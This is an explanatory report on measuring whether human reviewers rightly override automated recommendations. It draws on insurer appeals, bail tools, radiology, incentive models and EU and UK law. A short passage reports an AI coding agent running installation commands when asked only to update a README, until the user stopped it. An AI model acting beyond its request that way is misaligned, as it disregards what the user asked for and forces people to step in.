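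Insurers also have a reason to overturn their own refusals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and if the reviewer disagrees, that counts against the plan's quality rating. Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces have no such automatic outside review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces. Outside review may explain some of the difference, perhaps because insurers take more care over the first appeal.

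The 67% covers only standard requests to six large insurers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that success on appeal fell from 80.7% a year earlier. The insurers also didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

The best evidence about refusals as a whole comes from a random sample. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), outside experts re-examined prior authorization refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed refusals that same year. The two figures are based on different standards, and the experts could use only the records that insurers supplied, but the gap is still a strong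 reason not to treat the success rate of appeals as the error rate for all refusals.

### Disputes about what counts as right

The 13% also depends on which rules are applied. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. Physicians working for HHS's inspector general judged the scan medically necessary, and Medicare's own rules don't require an X-ray. But officials at the agency that runs Medicare said insurers could add their own criteria if these were evidence-based and didn't contradict Medicare's rules. The inspector general couldn't determine whether the agency would have allowed some of the refusals.

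Overturning the refusal would be a wrong override if the X-ray requirement is legitimate, and a correction if it isn't. Someone with the authority to interpret the rules could settle this dispute. But interpreting rules can't settle every dispute about values, such as how much risk of a crime justifies keeping a person in jail.

When people disagree about the standard, h and f have no single value. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 overrides, of which 70 are right by one standard and 30 by another. The overrides are useful by the first standard and harmful by the second, and further measurement cannot settle which standard to use. An organisation can report both results, or choose a standard before it judges its reviewers.

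The organisation can also test whether reviewers are consistent. A reviewer might see the same file twice, some weeks apart, or two files that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's name. If the decision changes, the reviewer is adding error by any standard that treats the two files alike. If reviewers consistently override for the same reason, they probably disagree with the system's rule. The organisation should then decide whether to change the rule, since otherwise the result will depend on who reviews the file.

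### Why people interrupt software agents

Some interruptions of software agents are clear corrections. In an example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, a user asked an agent to update a README file, which explains how to use a program. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

Many other interventions don't correct a mistake. *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a summary of Anthropic's research by the company Darwin AI, reports that people interrupt to supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, because the agent seems stuck or slow in 17%, and because they have had enough help to continue on their own in 7%. People in the last group are not overriding the agent, but a count of interruptions would include them.

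The reasons can also be hard to separate. If an agent lacked a fact that only the user knew, its plan may have been sensible but still wrong for the task. It is fair to the user to count the intervention as a caught error, but the intervention doesn't show that the agent reasoned badly.

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) records 29 interventions by the user of a system that translates C programs into Rust. Only six corrected an agent that had gone off track, while ten clarified the task and three dealt with technical failures. The agents asked for help 125 times, but other software answered 96 of those requests for the user. Without that software, the user might have intervened more than four times as often, even if the agents had worked just as well.

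Sometimes users stop an agent before it has done anything wrong. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people taking control to prevent mistakes, especially ones they couldn't undo, in tasks they had already had to repeat. Such a stop may prevent damage, but nobody knows what the agent would have done.

### When an override hides the outcome

The same problem affects decisions about people. If a judge overrides a recommendation to release a defendant and orders detention, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released. The outcome data are then *selective*, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

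Suppose that a recommendation to release is right if the defendant would return to court and commit no crime in the meantime. What the court can learn depends on both the recommendation and the judge's decision:

| The tool recommends | Judge accepts | Judge overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Defendant goes free, so the outcome is visible | Defendant stays in jail, so the outcome is hidden |
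| **Detention** | Defendant stays in jail, so the outcome is hidden | Defendant goes free, so the outcome is visible |

When the tool recommends release, the court can count the errors the judge missed, but it can't tell which overrides were right. When the tool recommends detention, the court can tell which overrides were right, but not how many wrong recommendations the judge accepted. It can't calculate both h and f in either case.

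The missing outcomes can make it very uncertain how often the tool was wrong and whether the overrides were right. Suppose the tool recommends release for 1,000 defendants. The judge releases 800, of whom 80 miss court or commit a crime, and detains the other 200. The court's records can't show how those 200 would have behaved. If all of them would have behaved well, every override was wrong and the tool's error rate was 8%. If all of them would have missed court or committed a crime, every override was right and the tool's error rate was 28%.

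A court that looked only for bad outcomes would count every detention as a success, since a detained person can't miss court. That would make judges who overrode many release recommendations look better than they were. A lender has the same problem, because an applicant it turns down never gets the chance to repay.

Decisions are often easier to check in medicine, because a later scan or a worsening condition may show whether the patient was ill, whatever the first decision was. But patients whom a radiologist clears may be less likely to have a second scan, and treatment can remove the evidence that it was needed.

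### Measuring whether overrides are right

An organisation that has kept the original recommendations can check both the recommendations and the final decisions against actual outcomes, if it observes outcomes for everyone. It needs other methods when outcomes are missing or selectively observed.

#### Blind second review

A second qualified reviewer can decide a sample of the cases without knowing what the system recommended or what the first reviewer did. If the second reviewer knows that a case was an override, they may defer to the first reviewer or look for a mistake.

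The sample has to include acceptances as well as overrides. In the two-hospital example, an auditor could check all 100 overrides and a random 300 of the 9,900 acceptances at each hospital. At the first hospital, the 300 acceptances would probably contain no errors. At the second, they would contain about 58, which, scaled up to all the acceptances, would mean the reviewers had caught less than 5% of the tool's mistakes. An auditor would usually check a larger share of overrides than of acceptances, and so would need to weight the results before combining them.

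The inspector general's review of insurers shows how much work this can take. Coding experts checked 430 refusals of requests and payments, and physicians examined 162 of them for medical necessity. If a physician thought the service had been necessary, a panel of three discussed the case. If the physician agreed with the insurer, the case went to the panel only when the physician wanted to consult colleagues. The panel could therefore remove false findings of error more easily than it could discover errors the first physician had missed, so the 13% may be somewhat low.

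The experts also knew that the insurer had refused each request, because they assessed it against the rules the insurer had cited. HHS OIG sampled only refusals, so its results show what share of refusals were wrong, but not how many requests the insurers approved when they should have refused them.

#### Seeded cases

A seeded case is one with a known answer that the organisation places among the real cases without telling the reviewer. Seeding some wrong recommendations and some right ones gives direct estimates of h and f. Seeding also avoids selective outcomes, because the answer doesn't depend on the reviewer's decision.

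Testing reviewers of a very good system takes hundreds of *right* recommendations, which an organisation interested only in missed errors might not think to include. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 78% to 97%, which may be precise enough. But if the system is wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer with a 90% catch rate helps only if they wrongly override less than about 0.9% of its right recommendations. Even a reviewer who overturned none of 300 right recommendations could have a true wrong-override rate of up to about 1%.

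Seeded cases also have to resemble real work. Cases whose answers are certain tend to be clear-cut, so reviewers may do better on them than on ambiguous ones. If a large share of the seeded recommendations are wrong, reviewers may become more suspicious and override more often than usual.

#### Comparing reviewers

Two reviewers who are randomly assigned cases from the same pool should see roughly the same mix. If one overrides 30% and the other 10% over thousands of cases, at least a fifth of the cases would be decided differently depending on who reviewed them. This shows that the reviewers are inconsistent with each other, but not which one is more accurate.

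Giving both reviewers the same 1,000 cases is more informative. Two reviewers who override 20% at random, as Ben does, would both override the same recommendation in about 40 cases. Two reviewers as accurate as Asha would do so in about 160 cases, and two like Chloe in about 50, if their mistakes were independent. Agreement well above chance is evidence against random overriding, even if nobody knows the right answers. It is much weaker evidence that the overrides are useful, because both reviewers may share a mistaken belief.

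Comparing judges can also recover some of the information lost when outcomes are observed only for released defendants. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, and the tool recommends releasing 1,000 defendants before each of two judges. The lenient judge detains 100, and 100 of the 900 released defendants miss court or commit a crime. The strict judge detains 200, and 80 of the 800 released defendants do so. The strict judge's 100 additional detentions prevented about 20 failures, so about 80 of those 100 people would have attended court and committed no crime.

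This calculation assumes that the strict judge also detains everyone the lenient judge would detain. It covers only the additional detentions, so it doesn't show whether the first 100 were justified.

Without random assignment, differences between reviewers are much harder to interpret. The American Hospital Association reports that success rates for appeals over inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. Insurers have different patients and refuse different requests, so an insurer that overturns 86% may be correcting worse initial decisions, or it may grant appeals more readily.

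#### Reason codes

An organisation can ask reviewers to record why they intervened, using a short list of categories. The instructions for classifying programming sessions in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) are a useful model. They separate four kinds of pushback:

- the user says that the agent got something wrong and wants it fixed
- the user refuses or reverses what the agent did
- the user stops the agent before it finishes
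- the user changes the approach because of what the agent did

The instructions exclude giving the next task, answering the agent's question and adding information that the agent couldn't have had. Whoever classifies an exchange must also write one sentence saying what in the user's message decided the classification and which part of the agent's work the user was referring to. A hospital could similarly separate "the tool misread the scan" from "I knew something that wasn't in the file" and "the tool was right, but the patient declined treatment".

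These codes could help the hospital decide what to fix, since a tool that misreads scans needs a different remedy from one that never receives the patient's history. They don't establish that an override was right, because a reviewer can sincerely but wrongly report that the tool misread a scan, or pick whichever category is quickest to select. Accepted recommendations usually have no reason code, so the records don't show which errors reviewers missed. The codes are more useful when a blind second reviewer also decides a sample of cases under each one, because overrides made for some reasons may be right far more often than those made for others.

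## Why organisations reward reviewers for intervening

A radiologist can accept a tool's finding with one click. Checking it takes several minutes and usually shows that the tool was right. Organisations that reward reviewers for intervening fear that people in this position will stop checking, and both economic theory and some well-documented failures support that fear.

### The cost of checking

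Reviewers may rely too much on a system even if they are attentive and know exactly how accurate it is. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model in which the reviewer either accepts a recommendation or works through the case independently. A right final decision earns the reviewer γ, a wrong one costs β, and independent work costs λ in time and effort whatever the result. If the recommendation has probability A of being right, and the reviewer working alone has probability S, the expected payoffs are:

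- accepting: Aγ − (1 − A)β
- working independently: Sγ − (1 − S)β − λ

A rational reviewer therefore accepts when:

A ≥ S − λ/(γ + β)

The system can be less accurate than the reviewer by a margin of up to the effort required divided by the stakes, where the stakes are the difference between the payoffs for a right and a wrong decision.

Suppose a reviewer earns £1 for a right decision, loses £1 for a wrong one, and values the effort of judging a case independently at 20p. Independent judgement is then worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, so a reviewer who would be 90% accurate alone accepts the output of any system that is at least 80% accurate. If the system is 82% accurate on 1,000 cases, accepting everything leaves 180 errors instead of 100. The reviewer loses £160 from the 80 extra errors but saves £200 of effort.

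Holstein and colleagues treat any such margin as a misalignment. But if the reviewer's stakes matched the real harm, accepting would be sensible, because the extra accuracy would not be worth the effort. Reviewers, however, seldom bear all the harm from their mistakes. If each error costs a patient £50, the 80 extra errors cost patients £4,000 and save £200 of effort.

As a remedy, Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for working independently and getting the right answer. A bonus of λ/S, about 22p in this example, exactly offsets the effort. Reviewers receive it even if their answer matches the system's, so it rewards independent work rather than disagreement. When they tested such bonuses on 180 people, the effect depended on which cases carried one.

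*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports that people in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. But they gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. A reviewer who has stopped checking carefully may therefore still override too often.

Employers can make approving automated decisions even more attractive. Robodebt, an Australian system that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets prioritised the number of notices over accuracy. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received.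 Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

A reward for intervening could offset pressures like these. Removing the target or the prohibition would be more direct, but checking would still take the reviewer effort.

### Why paying for accuracy gets expensive

An employer could instead pay reviewers for correct final decisions, whether they accepted or overrode the recommendation. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, found that motivating people to check a system costs more as the system improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, a summary of a discussion with Cachon, attributes this to workers expecting careful review to find almost nothing, so they put less effort into it.

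An article in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, says a firm might rationally respond by delaying the new system, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The article claims that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when errors are rare, but it gives no measurements. But a radiologist may well check carefully out of duty or fear of a lawsuit.

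*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a model in which a rational person makes no effort once the AI's proficiency passes a certain level. While the AI is still unreliable, the lost effort can outweigh what the AI contributes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' effort also depends on their beliefs about what the AI can do, which may be mistaken.

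Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. In their model, effort raises the catch rate, h, but each extra bit of effort is harder for the reviewer and raises h by less. The employer can't see the effort, so it bases pay on the final decisions. Reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation, so final accuracy is 1 − e(1 − h), where e is the system's error rate. Raising the catch rate by 10 percentage points therefore raises final accuracy by one point if the system is wrong 10% of the time, but by only a tenth of a point if it is wrong 1% of the time.

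Their first theorem covers linear pay, such as a fixed fee for each right decision. For reviewers who care only about average pay, sustaining a given level of effort costs at least C/e per case, where e is the error rate and C depends on the level of effort. Halving the error rate therefore doubles this minimum.

Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer 50p in effort and catches 80% of errors, while accepting without a check catches none. If e is the share of automated decisions that are wrong, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a right decision by 0.8e. The fee for each right decision therefore has to be at least 50p divided by 0.8e to cover the effort of checking.

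| Error rate before review | Fee per right decision | Average pay per case if the reviewer checks | Average pay per case if the reviewer accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £3.13 | £3.00 | £2.50 |
| 5% | £12.50 | £12.38 | £11.88 |
| 1% | £62.50 | £62.38 | £61.88 |
| 0.1% | £625.00 | £624.88 | £624.38 |

Checking always earns the reviewer 50p more, but the employer spends almost all the money on cases where the recommendation was already right. At an error rate of 1%, the employer spends about £62,400 on 1,000 cases to catch eight errors, or roughly £7,800 per error.

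The second theorem covers any pay rule that depends only on which final decisions are right and never pays less for a better record. This includes random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and payments for agreeing with other reviewers. For reviewers who care only about average pay, the minimum is now C log(1/e). Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% multiplies 1/e by a hundred but log(1/e) by only three. This minimum therefore rises far more slowly than 1/e, but it still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

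#### What the theorems assume

In their proof of the second theorem, Yin and colleagues require a single pay rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate. An employer that knows the error rate can do much better. At 1%, it could pay £111 for each batch of 100 cases with no mistakes. A reviewer who checked every case would have an 82% chance of the bonus, compared with 37% for one who checked none, which raises expected pay by just enough to cover £50 of effort. Average pay would be about 91p per case. But the employer would have to establish the right answer in all 100 cases, and careful reviewers would lose the bonus almost one time in five.

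Yin and colleagues also assume that pay can't fall below zero. If the employer could fine reviewers, it could pay 62.5p per case and deduct £62.50 for each mistake. This would give reviewers the same motive to check at an average cost of 50p per case, but few people would take a job where one missed error cancels the pay for 100 cases.

The assumption that reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation is less realistic. The physicians who judged heart sounds, for example, overturned some of their system's correct answers. When a system is nearly always right, overriding even a small share of its correct recommendations can add more errors than reviewers catch, so an employer could pay a great deal for reviewers' effort and get less accurate decisions.

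#### Paying for caught errors

Rewarding the reviewer only for errors caught avoids the growing cost. At an error rate of 1%, a bonus of £62.50 per caught error gives the reviewer the same reason to check as the fee in the table. The reviewer earns it on eight cases in 1,000, so it costs the employer an average of 50p per case rather than the fee's £62.38. The average stays at 50p however good the system becomes, because the bonus rises as the number of errors falls.

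This is a strong argument for rewarding interventions, but the calculation depends on the reviewer overriding only decisions that a check has shown to be wrong. When there are only two possible answers, a reviewer could also collect the bonus on every error by overriding every decision without checking.

Organisations can keep people checking without rewarding them for overriding real cases. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching errors in seeded cases, so that the reward no longer depends on how often the real system fails. Cachon suggests making inspection quicker and easier, which reduces the effort the employer must pay for. Knowledge at Wharton adds that people can direct their attention better if a system fails in predictable places. For example, a radiologist who knows that a tool makes more errors on scans from one type of machine can concentrate on those scans.

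### Bonuses, targets and professional credit

An explicit bonus might pay a reviewer for every override, for every correct override, or, as in Holstein and colleagues' design, for reaching the right answer independently. An organisation can award only the first without knowing the right answer, so it is the cheapest to administer and the easiest to earn with wrong overrides.

A performance target sets an expected number or rate, and the reward for meeting it may be a good appraisal or just avoiding a reprimand. Robodebt shows that a target can lead reviewers to neglect their duty to check, although the target there encouraged approval. A minimum override rate would encourage intervention instead, and it could easily go out of date. If a hospital sets a target of 10% and then buys a tool that is wrong 3% of the time, at least seven in every ten overrides by radiologists who meet the target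 will be wrong.

Reviewers can earn professional credit for intervening even without a formal reward scheme. Colleagues may praise a radiologist who spots a bleed that the tool missed, but they are unlikely to notice one who correctly leaves 50 findings unchanged. Reviewers can also respond to what they think their employer wants. The EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending that the JRC, the European Commission's research service, ran with 1,400 professionals. The professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether those interests were explicit or only implied. A manager who keeps asking for examples of caught errors could therefore influence decisions without offering a bonus.

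### Overrides as audit evidence

An organisation can use overrides as audit evidence to show a regulator or court that its reviewers do real work. Under EU law, adding a nominal reviewer doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. An acceptance can look the same in the records whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on the case or none, whereas an override shows that someone departed from the system's output. Managers may therefore encourage overrides even if no regulator has asked for them.

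The EDPS comes close to treating a low override rate as a warning sign. It recommends that external auditors examine how far reviewers rely uncritically on a system, and cites VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but writes that it "raises questions about the genuineness of autonomous human judgment".

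Under this wording, high agreement is a reason to investigate but not proof of failure, and the passage sets no acceptable rate. That caution is right, because a low override rate is ambiguous. The EDPS also states that its briefing offers no legal interpretation.

Elsewhere in the briefing, the EDPS writes that where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, "there should be a presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and apply effective oversight. An organisation with few overrides could reasonably fear that a regulator would make the same presumption. The EDPS suggests that auditors check for dependence on the system and for a culture that encourages challenge, but it doesn't mention checking for needless overrides. It doesn't present its list of suggestions as complete.

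Under the UK's Data Protection Act, a decision by a law-enforcement body counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, "among other things", how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person's characteristics. Profiling is the only factor named, so override rates may be considered but don't have to be. *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, gives the same "no meaningful human involvement" test for the UK GDPR, which covers most other organisations.

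The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, quoted by Keystone Law (2026), was that many are "likely relying on solely automated decisions" as part of the process. Many employers had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement.

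The ICO consulted on new draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (Mondaq, *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations on the Use of Automated Decision-Making*, 2026). The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which covers the guidance's effects, refers to "evidence of inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". Neither that statement nor the finding about employers includes an override rate. An employer that responded by setting a minimum override rate would be inventing its own measure of "meaningful".

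Override counts would also be weak evidence in a legal dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision rarely shows whether automation bias affected a reviewer, and that psychologists usually detect it through experiments. Recreating the conditions of a past decision would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, including time stamps that may reveal inattention. A hospital would probably have better evidence if it could show that radiologists had opened the images and had enough time to read them.

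### Article 14 and overcorrection

Laux and Ruschemeier worry that the EU's AI Act may lead providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to favour too many overrides. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it isn't enough for providers merely to notify reviewers about automation bias. On their reading, if automation bias occurs, that could itself be evidence that the provider had failed in its duty, and the provider could face a substantial fine.

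A provider could reduce that risk by designing its system to encourage people to reject the output. The organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about would bear the harm from the resulting wrong overrides. Providers may therefore promote too much intervention, much as reviewers may check too little when somebody else bears most of the harm from missed errors.

Providers also have reasons to avoid designs that encourage needless overrides. A hospital has little reason to buy a diagnostic tool whose design leads radiologists to reject good findings, and Article 14's duty to help reviewers interpret the output also works against needless overrides. The incentive Laux and Ruschemeier identify is plausible, but its effect hasn't been established, and nobody can yet observe how providers respond to the duties because they won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

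They also offer a defence of the Act's one-sided approach. Lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as it doesn't shift decision-making power to AI systems. On this view, preserving human autonomy justifies accepting occasional wrong overrides, and too much correction fits the purpose of oversight better than too little.

This defence is most persuasive where people disagree about the standard, as they may about a fair shortlist for a job. Someone has to decide what fairness requires, and there are good reasons for that to be a person who can answer for the choice. The defence is much less persuasive for a head scan, where the patient either has a bleed or doesn't. The patient gains nothing from the radiologist's autonomy if the radiologist uses it to dismiss a correct finding. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that overcorrection may violate the rights of the people affected.

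Even where the defence succeeds, it gives little support to rewards for intervening. It rests on the value of people using their own judgement, and a reviewer who overrides a recommendation to earn a bonus or meet a target may be setting that judgement aside.

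## How a reward for intervening changes a reviewer's decisions

A radiologist who earns the same fee for every correct final decision, and nothing for a wrong one, can expect to earn more by overriding the tool's finding when it is probably wrong and accepting it when it is probably right. A reward for intervening gives the radiologist extra money, praise or a better audit result for overriding, so they may start to override findings that are probably right.

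### How a bonus moves the threshold

Let p be the reviewer's probability that the recommendation is wrong, and a the pay for a correct final decision. If there are only two possible answers, accepting the recommendation earns (1 − p)a on average and overriding it earns pa. Overriding pays better when p is above 1/2, and the same threshold minimizes errors.

Now suppose the employer adds a bonus b for every override, right or wrong. Overriding earns pa + b, so the reviewer prefers it when:

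p > 1/2 − b/(2a)

If the reward for a correct decision (a) is £1 and the bonus for overriding (b) is 50p, the threshold for overriding falls to a 25% chance that the recommendation is wrong. If the reviewer thinks a recommendation is 70% likely to be right, accepting it earns 70p on average, while overriding it earns 80p including the bonus. Once the bonus reaches £1, the threshold is zero and the reviewer earns most by overriding everything.

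Paying only for overrides that turn out to be correct looks like the obvious repair. Let B be the bonus for a correct override and C the penalty for a wrong one. Overriding now earns p(a + B) − (1 − p)C, accepting still earns (1 − p)a, and the threshold is:

(a + C)/(2a + B + C)

This threshold equals 1/2 only if B = C, so a scheme that pays for proven catches and has no penalty still lowers it. With a at £1, B at £2 and C at zero, the threshold is 1/4, the same as with the flat 50p bonus. If the reviewer thinks a recommendation is 70% likely to be right, overriding it gives a 30% chance of £3, worth 90p, while accepting it is worth 70p. Requiring proof that an override was right therefore doesn't stop the reviewer from overriding recommendations that are probably correct.

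A large enough flat bonus can make it profitable to override everything, but a bonus for correct overrides, however large, can't lower the threshold to zero as long as correct acceptances also earn something. Paying only for caught errors, as described in the previous section, sets the threshold at zero.

Both results follow from the general version of the cut-off formula in Douer and Meyer, which has a separate payoff for each of the four outcomes. With a bonus B and a penalty C, the reviewer should override, as far as pay is concerned, when the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong recommendation than from a right one:

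(1 − e)/e × (a + C)/(a + B)

So the reviewer behaves as if a wrong override caused a loss of a + C and a missed error caused a loss of a + B. Pay sets the right threshold for overriding if the ratio of these losses matches the ratio of the real harms.

### A worked example

Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) is 1.5, and a missed error and a wrong override are equally bad. The reviewer earns £1 for a correct final decision.

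Without a bonus, the evidence must be at least nine times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one to justify an override. If both sets of suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d′ standard deviations apart, the cut-off is d′/2 + ln(9)/d′, or about 2.21, standard deviations above the average score for right recommendations. About 1.3% of right recommendations and 24% of wrong ones score above it. A £2 bonus for correct overrides lowers the required ratio to three and the cut-off to 1.48 standard deviations.

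| Bonus for a correct override | Threshold | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 24% | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| £1 | 1/3 | 40% | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| £2 | 1/4 | 51% | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| £4 | 1/6 | 64% | 12.7% | 15.0% |

In 10,000 cases, the reviewer without a bonus corrects 237 of the system's 1,000 errors and wrongly overrides 120 correct decisions, leaving 883 errors. The £2 bonus leads to 270 more corrections and 502 more wrong overrides, leaving 1,115 errors, which is more than with no reviewer. In this example, review stops reducing errors once the bonus passes roughly £1.30.

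The harm comes from the wrong overrides, which earn no bonus. A manager could easily miss them and mistake the result for success, because the reviewer now catches more than twice as many errors and every bonus went to a correct override. A minimum override rate of about 11% would have the same effect as the £2 bonus, since the reviewer overrides that often at a threshold of 1/4.

The same bonus would be right if a missed error did three times as much harm as a wrong override. The best threshold would then be K/(K + M) = 1/4, which is where the bonus puts it. If a wrong override counts as one unit of harm and a missed error as three, the reviewer without a bonus misses 763 errors and makes 120 wrong overrides, for a total of about 2,410 units. With the bonus, the total is about 2,100 units, or 13% lower. The threshold with the bonus does less harm than the one without it whenever a missed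 error is at least 1.9 times as bad as a wrong override.

The effect of a bonus also depends on the reviewer's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. A reviewer with no sensitivity should put every recommendation's probability of error at 10%. With a £2 bonus, this reviewer still accepts everything. But if the bonus rises above £8, the threshold falls below 10% and overriding everything pays best, which makes 90% of decisions wrong. A pilot with a small bonus might therefore show no change and still be a poor guide to the effect of a larger one.

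### Paying for the part of the job that leaves a record

A reviewer also chooses which cases to spend time on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to concentrate on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

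Their starkest result concerns a builder working on someone's home. The customer can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how careful or helpful the builder is. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that:

- the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, without any bonus
- time spent on one part of the job is exactly as tiring as time spent on the other
- the job is worthless to the customer if the builder puts nothing into the unmeasured part

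With any bonus for speed, however small, the builder gains more from spending each hour on speed than on care. The builder therefore stops taking care, and the job loses all its value. A fixed wage is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk and the customer can measure speed accurately.

Only the overrides in a radiologist's review are measured, so the builder's case suggests that a bonus for overrides would draw effort away from confirming correct findings.

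The comparison is imperfect, though, because looking for errors and confirming right answers are often the same activity. A radiologist has to study a scan before knowing whether there is an error to correct. Holmstrom and Milgrom recognize that the case for rewarding a measured task is stronger when doing more of it makes the unmeasured task easier. So their argument is a weak one against a bonus if the radiologist examines every scan in the same way. It is much stronger where reviewers can choose which cases to examine, what to change and how to describe the change.

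#### Easy cases

Suppose an obvious error takes two minutes to find and a subtle one takes twenty. A fixed bonus for each error caught then pays ten times as much per hour for obvious errors, regardless of which does more harm. A radiologist might correct dozens of mislabelled scans and leave the faint bleeds for later. These corrections would all be right, so override precision would look excellent.

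Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a related model by Baker, in which an imperfect measure of performance leads workers to put effort into the wrong situations, so employers do best to weaken the incentive. A hospital could instead pay reviewers more for catching harder or more serious errors, but it would have to know in advance which errors those were.

#### Contestable cases

Where reasonable people disagree about the right answer, an auditor may hesitate to call an override wrong, which can lower the reviewer's threshold for overriding even when the bonus and penalty are balanced. Suppose both are £2, so that the threshold should stay at 1/2. If auditors credit 30% of wrong overrides as correct but judge acceptances accurately, the threshold falls to 1/3.

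An individual override would be hard to criticise when the standard is vague, as in judging whether a shortlist is fair or a job applicant seems motivated. A reviewer who is rewarded for intervening and notices this has a reason to intervene most where the standard is vaguest. Together, these overrides could make outcomes depend heavily on who reviewed the file.

#### Trivial edits

If any change to the output counts as an intervention, a radiologist can earn the bonus by rewording the tool's report and leaving its finding alone. This wastes time, but it also removes much of the temptation to make wrong overrides. If any intervention earns £0.50 and rewording takes effort worth £0.05, accepting the finding and rewording the report earns (1 − p) × £1 + £0.45, compared with p × £1 + £0.50 for an override. The threshold for overriding is then 47.5%, close to the 50% before the bonus, whereas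 it would be 25% if only overrides earned the bonus.

So a loosely defined bonus may damage decisions less than a strict one. But nearly every case then shows an intervention, and the organisation can no longer use the count to see who is checking. When workers can manipulate a measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom advise setting the incentive by weighing the waste it causes against the real work it motivates, but here the bonus might motivate no real work.

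### Disagreement as a sign of ability

Reviewers may override decisions to look capable, even if nobody pays them to. In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, Levy (2004) analysed decision makers who care about their reputation and found that they contradict other people's recommendations too often, which economists call anti-herding. Some avoid taking advice even when it is free. Advisers who foresee this behaviour distort their recommendations, even if they care only about the outcome. A developer could likewise make a diagnostic tool's findings sound more certain than they are.

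*Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy, 2005) analyzes an example that closely resembles review. A judge has to decide whether to follow earlier rulings in similar cases, which are right with probability q. She also has her own reading of the law, which is right with probability t, a measure of her ability. She knows t, but the people who might promote her don't. They see her decision, but learn whether it was right only if the losing side appeals.

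In a court without appeals, a judge who cared only about being right would contradict the earlier rulings if her own reading disagreed with them and t was higher than q. Contradiction is therefore a sign of ability, because only a judge with very good information has reason to do it. Levy's careerist judge, who cares only about her reputation, sends this signal too often. Whenever her own reading disagrees, she contradicts the earlier rulings if her ability is above a cut-off that never exceeds 0.625, however reliable those rulings are. (The exact number depends on Levy's assumption that ability is spread evenly between 0.5, which is guesswork, and 1.)

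Suppose the earlier rulings act as a recommendation that is wrong 5% of the time. When a judge of ability 0.7 disagrees with it, the probability that it is wrong is only 11% by Bayes' rule, but she still overrides it. At an ability of 0.625 the probability is 8%, so concern for reputation alone gives these judges a threshold for overriding of 8% or less, while accuracy would require 50%.

The cut-off can't be much higher. If only the very best judges contradicted earlier rulings, observers would think more highly of a judge who contradicted one and was wrong than of a judge who followed one and was right. Every judge would then want to contradict earlier rulings, and doing so would no longer signal ability.

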